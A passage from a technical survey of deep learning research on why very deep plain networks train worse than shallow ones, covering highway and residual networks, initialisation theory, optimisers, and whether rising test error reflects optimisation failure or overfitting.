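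$$y=T(x)\odot H(x)+\big(1-T(x)\big)\odot x.$$

Here $H$ is an ordinary layer, $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and $T$ is a list of gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the input using a separate set of weights. A gate at 0 copies its entry of the input unchanged, and a gate at 1 replaces that entry with the ordinary layer's output. Srivastava and colleagues gave the gates negative starting biases so that an untrained network mostly copies its input. With a bias of −2, a typical gate starts at about 0.12.

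The gates roughly double the number of weights in a layer, so the highway networks had 50 units per layer and the plain ones 71, giving both about 5,000 weights per layer. For each kind of network, Srivastava and colleagues ran a random search of 40 runs over the learning rate, its decay rate, the momentum and the activation function, and compared the best result at each depth. The search makes it less likely that the deep plain networks did worse only because their settings suited shallow ones.

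The 10-layer plain network trained very well, but training loss rose substantially as plain networks got deeper. The 100-layer highway network did about as well as the 10-layer plain one. Two months later, the same three researchers published a fuller paper, *Training Very Deep Networks* (2015), in which they widened the search to 100 runs and also plotted the average of the ten best settings. Plain networks of 10 and 20 layers reached a mean loss below 0.0001. At 100 layers, the highway network's training loss was more than a hundred times lower than the plain network's.

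The widths stayed constant as depth increased, so the deeper plain networks had no obvious lack of capacity, and training loss alone is good evidence that they were harder to optimise. It doesn't show how well they classified new digits, and neither paper gives held-out results for these plain networks. A hundredfold ratio between very small losses may also mean little for accuracy, since a network with a mean loss of 0.01 already gives the right digit a probability of about 99% on average.

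In the fuller paper, Srivastava and colleagues also tested what the extra highway layers were doing. They forced one layer at a time in a trained 50-layer network to copy its input, then measured performance on the training set again. On MNIST, about 60% of the layers made almost no difference. On CIFAR-100, a harder set of small photographs in 100 classes, disabling any of the first 40 or so layers noticeably worsened performance. Training on the easier task, MNIST, had therefore produced something close to a shallower network with many copying layers.

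### Plain and residual networks with the same number of weights

In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) plotted training and test error side by side and called the rise in both as depth increased "degradation". They trained plain networks of 20, 32, 44 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. Each network divides nearly all its layers equally among three stages of 16, 32 and 64 filters, so the deeper networks have more layers in each stage but the same widths. All used batch normalisation, which rescales each filter's outputs over a batch of images to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then applies a learned scale and shift.

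The deeper plain networks had higher training and test error. At 110 layers, a plain network's error stayed above 60%. He and colleagues plotted these errors without tabulating them, but Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, later trained similar plain networks and reported the figures. With 20 layers, training error was 0.56% and test error was 8.18%. With 56 layers, they were 6.49% and 13.31%. The 5.9-point increase in training error more than accounts for the 5.1-point increase in test error, because the gap between training and test error was slightly smaller in the deeper network.

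Li and colleagues also trained the 56-layer network with a starting learning rate ten times lower, and its training error fell to 0.70%. This shows, without comparing depths, that the run at the higher rate had failed to optimise. The network's test error was still 10.83%, well above that of the 20-layer network.

On ImageNet, He and colleagues compared plain networks of 18 and 34 layers, again with equal widths, and then added shortcuts to make residual versions of both. A residual block computes

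$$y=x+F(x),$$

where $F$ is a stack of two ordinary layers. If the weights in $F$ go to zero, the block copies its input. (In the original design a rectifier follows the addition, but it leaves the copied input unchanged because that input has no negative entries.) To copy its input without the shortcut, a plain layer would need the particular weights that form an identity matrix. The table gives the top-1 errors on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs.

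| Depth | Plain | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 layers | 28.54% | 25.03% |

Going from 18 to 34 layers raised the plain network's error by 0.6 points and lowered the residual network's by almost 2.9. The 34-layer plain network also had a higher training error than the 18-layer one throughout training, while the 34-layer residual network had a considerably lower training error than its 18-layer counterpart.

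The shortcuts in this comparison contain no weights, so a plain network and its residual version have the same depth, width and number of weights. If the 34-layer plain network had done badly simply because it had too many weights for its training set, the residual one should have done badly too.

The residual network's low training error doesn't prove that the plain network could have matched it, because networks with equal numbers of weights can differ in capacity. A pair of plain layers can't in general compute $x+F(x)$ at the same width, since $F$ already uses all the units. To argue that the deep plain network could have reached a lower training error, He and colleagues relied on the shallower plain network.

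### Copying the shallow network into the deep one

The argument relies on building a good deep network by hand. It starts with a trained plain network of 18 layers and an untrained one of 34 layers whose stages have the same widths.

1. Copy the trained weights into the 18 corresponding layers of the deep network.
2. Make each of the 16 added layers an identity, so that it passes on its input unchanged. In a fully connected layer this means using the identity matrix $I$ and zero biases. The input $h$ comes from a rectifier and has no negative entries, so $\rho(Ih+0)=h$. In a convolutional layer, each filter has a weight of 1 at its centre for one input channel and zeros everywhere else.
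3. The deep network now computes the same function as the shallow one and makes the same errors on the training set.
4. The lowest training error within the deep network's reach is therefore no higher than the one the shallow network attained.

If training from random weights ends at a higher training error than the constructed network's, the excess is due to optimisation failure, not limited capacity or overfitting. The constructed network would also match the shallow one on new photographs, so extra depth need not increase test error.

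Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, had used such a construction a month earlier to save training time. They found that an added layer must be at least as wide as the layer below it, and that it can use rectifiers but not sigmoids, which can't reproduce their input over the required range. If the layer uses batch normalisation, the learned scale and shift must be set to undo the normalisation, using averages estimated from the training data. When Chen and colleagues deepened a trained ImageNet network this way and continued training, it reached good accuracy much sooner than an identical network that started from random weights.

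The requirement on width is easy to violate. When He and Sun kept running time constant, they replaced layers of 256 filters with layers of 160 or 128. A layer with 160 filters can't pass on 256 separate channels unchanged, so the deeper network may not contain the shallower one. Their experiment with two to eight added layers largely avoids this problem because it kept the full width. Copying is still not quite exact, because a pair of their 2×2 filters loses one row and one column at the edge of an 18×18 grid.

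*Embedding Principle in Depth for the Loss Landscape Analysis* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2022) proved a more general version for fully connected networks. A layer can be inserted without changing the network's outputs on the training examples if the layer is at least as wide as the narrower of its two neighbours and the non-linear function has a straight segment, as a rectifier does. If the gradient is zero at the shallow network's solution, it is also zero at the corresponding solution in the deeper network.

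Bai and colleagues found that gradient descent visits such solutions in small networks. In one experiment, a network with three hidden layers stalled at the same loss as a network with one, while computing almost the same function, and later improved. They also showed that a local minimum of the shallow network can become a saddle point in the deeper one, and gradient descent can usually escape saddle points. A deeper network therefore has some advantages in training, which makes the failure of the plain image classifiers more puzzling.

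The same reasoning applies to two networks of equal depth when one can represent everything the other can. In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) replaced the fixed shortcuts in a 110-layer residual network with learned 1×1 filters. The new network could represent everything the old one could, because the filters could learn to copy their input exactly. But training error rose, and test error went from 6.61% to 12.22%. The group therefore attributed the worse result to optimisation.

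In all these cases, the argument proves that a good solution exists but doesn't explain why training fails to find it. Nor does it show that copying a shallow network is the best use of the extra layers. Kaiming He and colleagues thought exact identity mappings were unlikely to be optimal in practice, and suggested only that the best functions might be closer to an identity than to zero.

The argument also does not predict that every deep network without shortcuts will train badly. Chen and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet from random weights, with 25 layers on the shortest path from input to output and 47 on the longest. They wrote that depth seemed much less of an obstacle than earlier researchers had believed. Their networks had parallel branches and batch normalisation, and the team used a different optimiser. Any of these may have helped.

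### Gradient sizes and longer training

The best-known possible cause was the vanishing gradient, in which the gradient shrinks as it passes back to the lowest layers. Glorot and Bengio had tried to prevent this with better-scaled starting weights. Kaiming He and colleagues thought it was unlikely to be causing the degradation in their networks, because batch normalisation keeps the forward signals from dying out. They also checked the norms (overall sizes) of the gradients and found them healthy, but gave no figures.

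The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) nevertheless attributes the poor results of deep plain networks to vanishing gradients. Its example is a 30-layer sigmoid network, in which the gradient at the first layer is about $2\times10^{-19}$ times as large as at the last. Such a small gradient is unsurprising because the slope of a sigmoid is never more than 0.25, but the networks that He and colleagues tested had rectifiers and batch normalisation.

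They checked only the size of the gradient. A gradient of normal size can still be a poor guide to how the weights should change. *Transforming Rank* (2026) argues that gradients in plain networks become less varied with depth, and that shortcuts help preserve this variety.

Kaiming He and colleagues also trained for three times as many iterations, and the degradation persisted. This makes it unlikely that the deep network just needed a little more training. Training could still have been very slow, however. They conjectured that deep plain networks might converge at exponentially low rates, in which case tripling the iterations would make little difference. They left the cause for future study.

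Some accounts still misdiagnose the problem. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, correctly reports that training accuracy fell as He and colleagues added layers, but attributes the fall to "reasons related to overfitting". Overfitting would lower accuracy only on new photographs.

### How much a 0.6-point difference can show

The plain ImageNet networks differ by 0.6 points in validation error, or about 300 of 50,000 photographs. He and colleagues reported one run of each. Results vary between runs of the same network because the starting weights and the order of the photographs are random, so without repeated runs we can't tell exactly how much of the difference is due to chance.

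Later measurements of how much accuracy varies with the random seed give a rough idea of which differences could be chance. *ResNet strikes back* (2021) trained a residual network on ImageNet with 100 seeds and found a standard deviation of about 0.1 points in accuracy. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) found a similar standard deviation and a range of about 0.5 points between the best and worst seeds, even though all the runs shared most of their starting weights. If plain networks vary as little, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of about $0.1\times\sqrt2\approx0.14$ points. A difference of 0.6 points would then be about four standard deviations and very unlikely to be chance. He and Sun's rise of 0.3 points, from 33.9% to 34.2%, would be only about two standard deviations.

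This calculation assumes that a 34-layer plain network varies as little between runs as a modern residual one. It may well vary more, since networks that are hard to train often do, as Erhan and colleagues had found with unpretrained networks on MNIST. Other evidence for degradation is more secure, especially the 34-layer network's higher training error throughout the ImageNet run. Deeper plain networks also did worse on CIFAR-10, where the differences were much larger.

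### A 1,202-layer network that fitted its training set

He and colleagues then built a residual network of 1,202 layers for CIFAR-10. It trained without difficulty, and its training error fell below 0.1%. Its test error was 7.93%, compared with 6.43% for a residual network of 110 layers with similar training error. Almost all of the 1.5-point difference therefore comes from the deeper network's larger gap between training and test error.

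The 6.43% was the best of five runs, which averaged 6.61% with a standard deviation of 0.16 points. The report gives only one figure for the larger network. Using the smaller network's average instead of its best run reduces the difference to about 1.3 points, which is still large compared with the variation between runs.

He and colleagues attributed this result to overfitting. The larger network had 19.4 million weights, more than eleven times as many as the 110-layer one, and they thought it might be unnecessarily large for 50,000 photographs. They had not used dropout, which switches off random units during training and often reduces overfitting. They suggested stronger regularisation might improve the result, but left the experiment for later.

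The evidence that the 1,202-layer network overfitted is weaker than the evidence that optimisation failed in the plain networks, though overfitting is a reasonable first guess. A higher training error, together with the copying argument, shows directly that training missed a better fit, whereas equal training errors with different test errors show only that the two solutions generalise differently. Bengio and colleagues had seen equal training errors on MNIST in 2006 and suspected that the lower layers were badly trained. The obvious tests for overfitting in the 1,202-layer network would have been to add training data or regularisation and see whether the difference in test error shrank.

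Some evidence also suggests that a thousand layers were not inherently too many for CIFAR-10. In their work on identity mappings the next year, He's group reordered the operations in each block and reached a test error of 4.62% with 1,001 layers. They reported that the new design was easier to train and also generalised better, so the improvement doesn't show whether optimisation failure or overfitting had held back the original.

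### The same reasoning across 500 architectures

Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021), in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, compared training errors across 500 randomly sampled convolutional architectures. They trained each one on ImageNet and eight other image collections to see whether designs that suit ImageNet also suit other tasks. Test error rose with depth on three collections: Powerline (8,000 aerial images with or without power lines), Natural (25,000 photographs of scenes in six classes) and CIFAR-100. The best networks on all three had fewer than ten blocks.

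To find out whether the deeper networks were overfitting, Tuggener and colleagues plotted training error against depth. It rose much as test error did, so they concluded that overfitting was not the reason the shallower networks did better. Deeper networks did usually fit the training set less well, but the plots don't show whether the gap between training and test error also grew with depth, so overfitting could still have made a smaller contribution.

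The trend is unlikely to be due to chance. Tuggener and colleagues trained two of the architectures 250 times each on CIFAR-10, and the two sets of errors hardly overlapped. The sample of 500 networks also reduces the influence of any single run.

Slow training is harder to rule out, because the networks trained for only 20 epochs on Powerline and Natural, and 30 on CIFAR-100. Tuggener and colleagues continued training the five best and five worst networks on Powerline and Natural to 100 epochs. The worst five on Natural improved clearly, though the ranking changed little on either collection. They did not report a similar check for CIFAR-100.

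The sampling rule also makes the result harder to interpret, because all 500 networks needed roughly the same amount of computation, about 360 to 400 million operations per image. A deeper network therefore generally had to use less computation elsewhere, often by being narrower. This means the copying argument doesn't apply to most pairs in the sample, and the deeper networks' higher training error may come from limited capacity. That is a particular concern on CIFAR-100, where narrower networks had much higher errors. On Powerline and Natural, total width had no significant relationship with error, so optimisation failure is the more plausible explanation there. Training error still rose with depth even though all the networks were built from residual blocks, which include shortcuts.

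## 2016 to 2026: very deep networks made trainable, and the test error that remained

If a deep network does worse than a shallow one because training fails, better training should remove the difference in test error. From 2016 onwards, researchers learned to train plain networks with hundreds or thousands of layers, and residual networks without batch normalisation. Most wanted faster or simpler training, but their results also test this explanation. Better training removed most of the deep network's disadvantage in some experiments, but in others the deep networks fitted their training sets perfectly and still did worse on new data.

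### How depth changes signals and gradients

Glorot and Bengio had scaled their starting weights to keep a signal's variance steady from layer to layer. Theoretical work by Poole and colleagues (2016) and Schoenholz and colleagues (2017) added the requirement that signals from different inputs should stay distinguishable. Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) extended this theory to convolutional networks in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*.

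The theory is simplest for a fully connected network with very wide layers. Suppose the starting weights in a layer of width $N$ are random with variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, and the biases have variance $\sigma_b^2$. If $q_l$ is the variance of the numbers that enter the non-linear function $\phi$ in layer $l$, then

$$q_{l+1}=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb E\big[\phi(\sqrt{q_l}\,z)^2\big]+\sigma_b^2,$$

where $z$ is a standard normal random number. With the hyperbolic tangent, $q$ soon settles at a fixed value $q^*$. What happens to small differences between inputs then depends on

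$$\chi=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb E\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}\,z)^2\big],$$

where $\phi'$ is the slope of $\phi$. On average, each layer multiplies the squared distance between two very similar signals by $\chi$. It also multiplies the variance of the gradient by $\chi$ as the gradient passes back.

When $\chi$ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase. Signals from different inputs converge until they are nearly identical at the last layer, and gradients vanish. With $\chi=0.9$, a hundred layers multiply the gradient's variance by about 0.00003. When $\chi$ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase. Signals from similar inputs diverge until they look unrelated, and gradients explode. With $\chi=1.1$, a hundred layers multiply the variance by about 14,000. An engineer can avoid both problems with a critical initialisation, which sets $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_b$ so that $\chi=1$.

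In the ordered phase, the differences between the signals fade over a typical depth of $\xi=-1/\ln\chi$ layers, or about 9.5 layers when $\chi=0.9$. To test the theory, Xiao and colleagues trained convolutional networks of 10 to 600 layers on MNIST with many values of $\sigma_w$. The networks trained well up to a depth of roughly $6\xi$, or about 57 layers when $\chi=0.9$. The starting weights alone therefore predicted well the depth at which optimisation would fail.

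### Plain networks with up to 10,000 layers

Even when $\chi=1$, a layer may stretch signals in some directions and shrink them in others, and over thousands of layers these distortions compound. Orthogonal weight matrices avoid this because they preserve the length of every signal. Xiao and colleagues compared orthogonal starting weights with independent random ones of the same variance, set at the critical scale, in a 4,000-layer plain network for MNIST. With independent weights, training and test accuracy were both below 60% after about 60 epochs. With orthogonal weights, test accuracy passed 60% after one epoch and reached 95% after about seven. Only the starting weights differed, so the slow run was a failure of optimisation.

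CIFAR-10 gave a different result. Plain networks of 32 to 8,192 layers with orthogonal weights reached 100% training accuracy. (The paper's text reports 100% for the deepest network, but according to a caption its run ended early.) Test accuracy fell as depth increased, to about 70% at 2,048 layers, and the deepest network did only slightly better than a fully connected one. Because training error was zero, the drop looks like overfitting.

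Xiao and colleagues instead suspected the way the starting weights were spread over each filter. A 3×3 filter with equally large weights in all nine places mixes each position of the image with its neighbours. The theory predicts that thousands of such layers remove all spatial detail. The network can still memorise its training images, but it loses the main advantage of a convolutional design.

They tested this with five sets of random starting weights, ranging from filters with all their weight at the centre to filters with weight spread evenly. The more evenly they spread the weight, the faster test accuracy fell with depth. They then combined the centre-only filters with orthogonal weights and called the method Delta-Orthogonal initialisation. At the start of training, each layer passes on every position without mixing it with its neighbours. The weights away from the centre begin at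 zero, but training can change them.

With this method, plain networks of 1,250, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 layers all trained in about the same number of epochs. The 10,000-layer network reached 99% test accuracy on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10, so its gap between training and test error on CIFAR-10 was at most 18 points, compared with about 30 points for the earlier 2,048-layer network. If the earlier network had done badly because it had too many weights for 50,000 images, a network almost five times as deep should have done worse.

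It is hard to say whether the improvement came from reducing overfitting or from fixing an optimisation failure. The earlier network already fitted its training set, yet changing its starting weights helped. Bengio and colleagues had seen something similar in 2006, when pretraining lowered test error but not training error, which was already almost perfect.

Xiao and colleagues also found that test accuracy levelled off after tens or hundreds of layers, and suggested that shortcuts and batch normalisation do more than make training easier. The 82% was well below what plain networks could achieve, partly because the networks that scored it shrank each image to 8×8 positions in their early layers to save computation. A 50-layer network without this shrinking reached 89.9%.

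### Residual networks without batch normalisation

In an ordinary residual network, signals grow instead of fading. Each block adds its output to its input, and with standard starting weights the two have about the same variance, so the variance doubles at every block. A 110-layer residual network has 54 blocks, enough to multiply the variance by about $10^{16}$. Batch normalisation limits this growth. In *Fixup Initialization*, Zhang, Dauphin and Ma (2019) set out to control it with starting weights alone.

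For a network with $L$ blocks and $m$ layers in the branch $F$ of each block, their method has three steps:

1. Set the last layer of every branch to zero, so that each block begins by copying its input. Set the network's output layer to zero too.
2. Start the other layers in each branch from standard random weights multiplied by $L^{-1/(2m-2)}$. With 54 blocks and two layers per branch, this factor is about 0.14.
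3. Add a trainable multiplier to each branch and a single trainable bias before each layer and each non-linear function.

The factor in the second step depends on $L$ because gradient steps in different branches change the network's output in similar directions. Their effects add up, so each branch should contribute only about $1/L$ of the intended change.

Hongyi Zhang and colleagues trained residual networks of up to 10,000 layers on CIFAR-10 this way. After one epoch, their test accuracy matched that of networks with batch normalisation. The team stopped there because such deep networks took so much computation to run. The result covers only the beginning of training, so it doesn't show what final training or test error the networks would have reached, although people often describe it as successful training at 10,000 layers.

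A 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet with Fixup had a lower training error than the same network with batch normalisation, but a higher test error (27.6% compared with 23.6%). Optimisation failure can't explain the higher test error, because the Fixup network fitted the training set better.

The team diagnosed overfitting and tried Mixup, a form of regularisation that trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. Mixup lowered the Fixup network's test error from 27.6% to 24.0%, and that of the network with batch normalisation from 23.6% to 23.3%. The difference between them shrank from 4.0 points to 0.7. The team chose the strength of Mixup separately for each network, so the comparison did not favour whichever needed less regularisation. Mixup helped mainly the network that appeared to be overfitting, which is better evidence of overfitting than the loss curves alone.

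Both networks had 50 layers, so the experiment did not directly test the effect of depth. But it showed that batch normalisation affected generalisation as well as training, because replacing only its effect on training left a larger gap between training and test error.

### Deep networks without shortcuts on ImageNet

Rectifiers make signals from different inputs increasingly alike. Suppose two signals have cosine similarity $c$, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In a wide layer of rectifiers with the critical scale of starting weights, the similarity after the layer is

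$$C(c)=c+\frac1\pi\Big(\sqrt{1-c^2}-c\arccos c\Big).$$

If two inputs start with a similarity of 0, their similarity rises to about 0.32 after one layer, 0.74 after five and 0.99 after fifty. The last layers of a deep network therefore receive nearly the same signal for every input.

Martens, Ballard and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers*, developed Deep Kernel Shaping to prevent this. They replace each non-linear function $\phi(x)$ with $\gamma(\phi(\alpha x+\beta)+\delta)$, where $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are fixed numbers. They choose these numbers based on the structure of the whole network so that its output roughly preserves the similarities between inputs. If the output preserved them exactly, the network would be linear at the start of training, and gradient descent might have difficulty making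 it do anything more complicated.

With this method, plain networks trained on ImageNet about as fast as residual ones, but only with a stronger optimiser. The researchers mostly used K-FAC, which estimates the curvature of the loss and uses it to choose better steps, much as Martens's Hessian-free method did. K-FAC alone was not enough. The paper describes the drop in generalisation as small.

Martens and colleagues also found in early experiments that networks without shortcuts trained slowly and had a larger gap between training and test accuracy, but that slow training was by far the more serious problem. The resulting poor fit lowered test accuracy about as much as training accuracy, so they compared methods mainly by training accuracy. A gap calculated from their results can look smaller than it is, because they measured training accuracy on randomly altered photographs, which are usually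 harder to classify, and test accuracy on unaltered ones.

Zhang, Botev and Martens (2022), in *Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, describe the same earlier results less favourably, saying that the plain networks overfitted significantly more than residual ones. Their method uses "leaky" rectifiers, which multiply negative numbers by a small factor instead of replacing them with zero. They choose the factor to suit the network's depth, so that two inputs with a similarity of 0 end with a similarity of 0.9 or 0.95 at any depth.

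The table gives accuracy on held-out ImageNet photographs after 90 epochs. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual small-batch method. The plain networks have no shortcuts or normalisation.

| Network | SGD: 50 / 101 layers | K-FAC: 50 / 101 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, ordinary rectifiers, critical start | 63.7% / 41.6% | 72.6% / 71.8% |
| Plain, tailored leaky rectifiers | 71.0% / 70.0% | 74.6% / 74.2% |
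| Residual, with batch normalisation | 76.3% / 77.9% | 76.4% / 77.8% |

Going from 50 to 101 layers lowered accuracy by 22 points with ordinary rectifiers and SGD, but by only 0.8 points with K-FAC. The 101-layer network gained 30 points from the change of optimiser, while the residual networks gained almost nothing. These are held-out accuracies, so they don't separate training error from the gap between training and test error, but such a large improvement is very hard to explain unless the change of optimiser fixed an optimisation failure.

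Longer training also helped. After 180 epochs with K-FAC, the tailored 101-layer network reached 75.9%, and its gap to the residual network shrank from 3.6 to 1.7 points. More training would probably not have halved the gap if overfitting had caused all of it. SGD could match K-FAC on the 50-layer plain network, but it needed just over twice as many epochs.

Better optimisation therefore recovered most of the accuracy that plain networks lost with extra depth, but the extra layers still did not improve accuracy. Going from 50 to 101 layers raised the residual network's accuracy by 1.4 points with K-FAC and lowered the tailored plain network's by 0.4. The remaining difference between the two could come from slower training, a larger gap between training and test error, or both.

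Guodong Zhang and colleagues also trained networks with batch normalisation but no shortcuts, like Kaiming He's plain networks. With SGD, accuracy fell from 72.6% at 50 layers to 43.4% at 101. They cite a 2019 theoretical finding by Yang and colleagues that gradients in such networks grow exponentially with depth. Kaiming He and colleagues had reported healthy gradients in their plain networks. Both findings may be right, since exponential growth could still be modest in a 34-layer network.

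### Why a network can train easily and generalise badly

Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2020), in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, asked how depth affects training and generalisation separately. They used the neural tangent kernel, which measures how far a gradient step on one example changes the network's output on another. For a network $f$ with weights $\theta_1,\theta_2,\dots$ and a single output, it is

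$$\Theta(x,x')=\sum_i\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_i}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial\theta_i}.$$

In an infinitely wide network, the kernel stays constant throughout training. With squared loss and very small steps, the average outputs of such networks on the training examples after time $t$ are

$$\mu_t=\big(I-e^{-\eta\Theta t}\big)Y,$$

where $Y$ is the list of correct answers, $\Theta$ is the matrix of kernel values between training examples and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The error splits into independent parts, one for each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ of the matrix, and each part shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$. The largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate to about $2/\lambda_{\max}$. The slowest part of the error therefore shrinks at a rate proportional to $1/\kappa$, where

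$$\kappa=\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}$$

is the condition number. A network with a very large condition number takes too long to train.

A small example shows how depth can cause trouble in two opposite ways. Take two training examples and suppose the kernel matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.999\\0.999&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are 1.999 and 0.001, so the condition number is 1,999. The network learns the difference between the two answers about two thousand times more slowly than it learns their average. This resembles a deep network in the ordered phase, where all inputs produce nearly the same signal.

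If the off-diagonal entries are 0 instead, the condition number is 1 and the network learns both answers quickly. But a gradient step on one example doesn't change the prediction for any other. If a new example has a kernel value of 0 with both training examples, its average prediction stays at zero whatever the training labels are. This resembles a deep network in the chaotic phase.

Xiao and colleagues calculated how quickly each effect grows with depth $l$. The table summarises their results for fully connected networks with $m$ training examples.

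| Starting weights | Condition number | Predictions on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered, $\chi<1$ | grows roughly as $1/(l\chi^l)$ | still depend on the data at any depth |
| Critical, $\chi=1$ | approaches $(m+2)/2$ | shrink towards zero as $1/l$ |
| Chaotic, $\chi>1$ | approaches 1 | shrink towards zero exponentially |

The slow $1/l$ decay at $\chi=1$ helps explain why the critically initialised networks with thousands of layers could still generalise. The theory also explains why test accuracy fell on CIFAR-10. As depth increases, the kernel of a convolutional network without a final layer that averages over positions approaches that of a fully connected network.

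They checked the predictions by training finite-width convolutional networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a 20-by-20 grid of depths and weight scales. Deep in the chaotic phase, every network fitted its training set perfectly but had a test accuracy of about 10%, the same as guessing. In the ordered phase, training accuracy fell with depth, but the networks that could still train also generalised.

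The curves from a chaotic network would look like extreme overfitting, with a training error of zero and a test error of 90%. But smaller starting weights gave much better test accuracy on the same images with the same number of layers.

Networks of ordinary width leave the regime the theory describes, especially when they train at high learning rates. The theory also doesn't explain why shortcuts succeed, because in its calculations for rectifier networks, adding them did not change how the condition number varies with depth.

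### Test loss that falls and then rises with depth

Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2021), in *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks*, studied the effect of depth in networks that train without difficulty. They trained residual networks of 10 to 100 layers, with batch normalisation, on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. In the main experiments they used 16, 32 or 64 filters in the first stage and three random seeds for each network. Every network reached 100% training accuracy and a squared loss close to zero.

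Nichani and colleagues found that test loss fell and then rose as they added layers, at all three widths. They had no trouble training any of the networks, and they attributed the rise to the capacity of the deep models. Results from the 1,202-layer residual network had suggested such a pattern in 2015, but Nichani and colleagues tested 18 depths and repeated their runs.

In another set of networks, which started with only eight filters, training loss had not reached zero even at the largest depths. Test loss fell and then levelled off instead of clearly rising. The team concluded that extra depth starts to hurt once a network can fit its training set.

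Nichani and colleagues also repeated the test without gradient descent. For an infinitely wide network, one can calculate the result of training by solving a set of linear equations with the neural tangent kernel. The solution fits the training set exactly and involves no learning rate or random starting weights. They did this for convolutional networks of increasing depth, using 250 images of planes and 250 of trucks. Test loss again fell and then rose with depth.

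They explained the pattern with a simplified network without non-linear functions. Its kernel has the form $x^{\top}\Theta_D x'$, where the matrix $\Theta_D$ depends on the depth $D$ and determines which patterns in an image the network learns most easily. In a shallow version that averages over positions before its output, the easiest pattern to learn covers a large area of the image. As depth increases, that pattern shrinks to a single pixel, and the network no longer uses relationships between neighbouring pixels. The best depth is in between, where the easiest patterns to learn are about the right size for the task.

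They tested this explanation on handwritten zeros and ones. They chose a linear rule that classified 100 digits exactly, then fitted the simplified network to ten of them at a time. Test loss was lowest at about the depth where $\Theta_D$ matched the rule best. The deeper versions did worse because, among the many solutions that fitted the ten digits, they learned a less suitable one. They can't have been memorising noise, since the labels contained none.

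### Whether equal training accuracy rules out an optimisation cause

These residual networks had equal training accuracy, and their training loss was close to zero. Squared loss can't be negative, so no other training procedure could have fitted the training set much better. The networks therefore did not suffer from optimisation failure. Equal accuracy alone would not have shown this, because networks with the same training accuracy can have different training losses.

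The training procedure could still have influenced which of many near-perfect fits each network reached. Nichani and colleagues trained networks of every depth for 500 epochs, with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell tenfold every 200 epochs. These settings may have suited a network of 18 layers better than one of 100. In the theory of Xiao and colleagues, the highest workable learning rate falls with depth $l$, in proportion to $1/l$ at a critical initialisation and exponentially in the chaotic phase. Those formulas don't cover residual networks with batch normalisation, but they are a reason to tune the learning rate separately at each depth, as Srivastava and colleagues did with their plain and highway networks. If test loss still rose with depth after such tuning, an unsuitable learning rate would be a much less likely explanation.

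The exact kernel solution partly addresses this concern, because its test loss can rise with depth even though it has no optimiser settings to get wrong. However, the calculation used only 500 images and assumed infinitely wide networks, so the settings may still have affected the residual networks.

The networks also differed in more than depth, because beyond 30 layers every added block went into the third of the network's four stages, where the layers are wider and the images smaller. Adding blocks to the third stage gave worse test loss than adding them to the first. The depth at which test loss begins to rise may therefore depend on where the new layers go. In another experiment, larger filters raised test loss without adding any layers.

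### A 2026 comparison of VGG, ResNet and GoogLeNet

Fischer and Pitts (2026), in *The Effective Depth Paradox*, compared three older families of image classifiers on CIFAR-10: VGG, a plain network; ResNet, a residual network; and GoogLeNet, whose modules run several branches in parallel. They trained all the networks for 100 epochs with batch normalisation and the same settings, using five random seeds.

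| Family | Layers and mean test accuracy |
|---|---|
| VGG | 11: 69.1%; 13: 70.3%; 16: 71.5%; 19: 71.8% |
| ResNet | 18: 69.8%; 34: 73.2%; 50: 76.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 22: 72.4% |

Accuracy in the plain VGG networks levelled off but did not fall. Adding the last three layers raised it by 0.3 points, which is no more than the standard deviation between runs. The ResNets kept improving up to 50 layers, although the 50-layer version also uses a different type of block.

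Fischer and Pitts attribute the plateau at least partly to optimisation. Training loss fell more slowly and less steadily in the 19-layer VGG than in the 50-layer ResNet or in GoogLeNet, and gradients were weaker in the deeper VGG networks. This is reasonable evidence that the VGG network was harder to train than the other two, but weaker evidence about the effect of depth, because the families differ in much more than the number of layers. They also did not compare test accuracy at equal training loss, which would have shown whether the families also differed in how well they generalised.

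Fischer and Pitts propose "effective depth", the average number of layers along the possible paths through a network, as a better guide than the layer count. A residual block with two layers has one path through both layers and another that skips them, so its effective depth is 1. Across the eight networks, however, the correlation with accuracy was 0.93 for effective depth and 0.94 for ordinary depth. They acknowledge that their sample is too small to show which measure is better.

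These accuracies need checking. The best network here reached only 76.1% on CIFAR-10, while Kaiming He's 110-layer residual network had reached about 93% in 2015. The 76.1% is close to the 76.3% that Guodong Zhang and colleagues reported for a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet, a much harder task. Until someone explains or reproduces these results, they are weak evidence about how depth affects accuracy on CIFAR-10.

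## 2017 to 2026: why a gap or a rising test loss does not prove overfitting

The residual networks that Nichani and colleagues compared had all fitted their training images perfectly, so the gap between their training and test error equalled their entire test error. From 2016 onwards, researchers found that causes other than overfitting can produce such a gap, or a test loss that falls and then rises, though many people would take either pattern as proof of overfitting.

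### Fitting random labels

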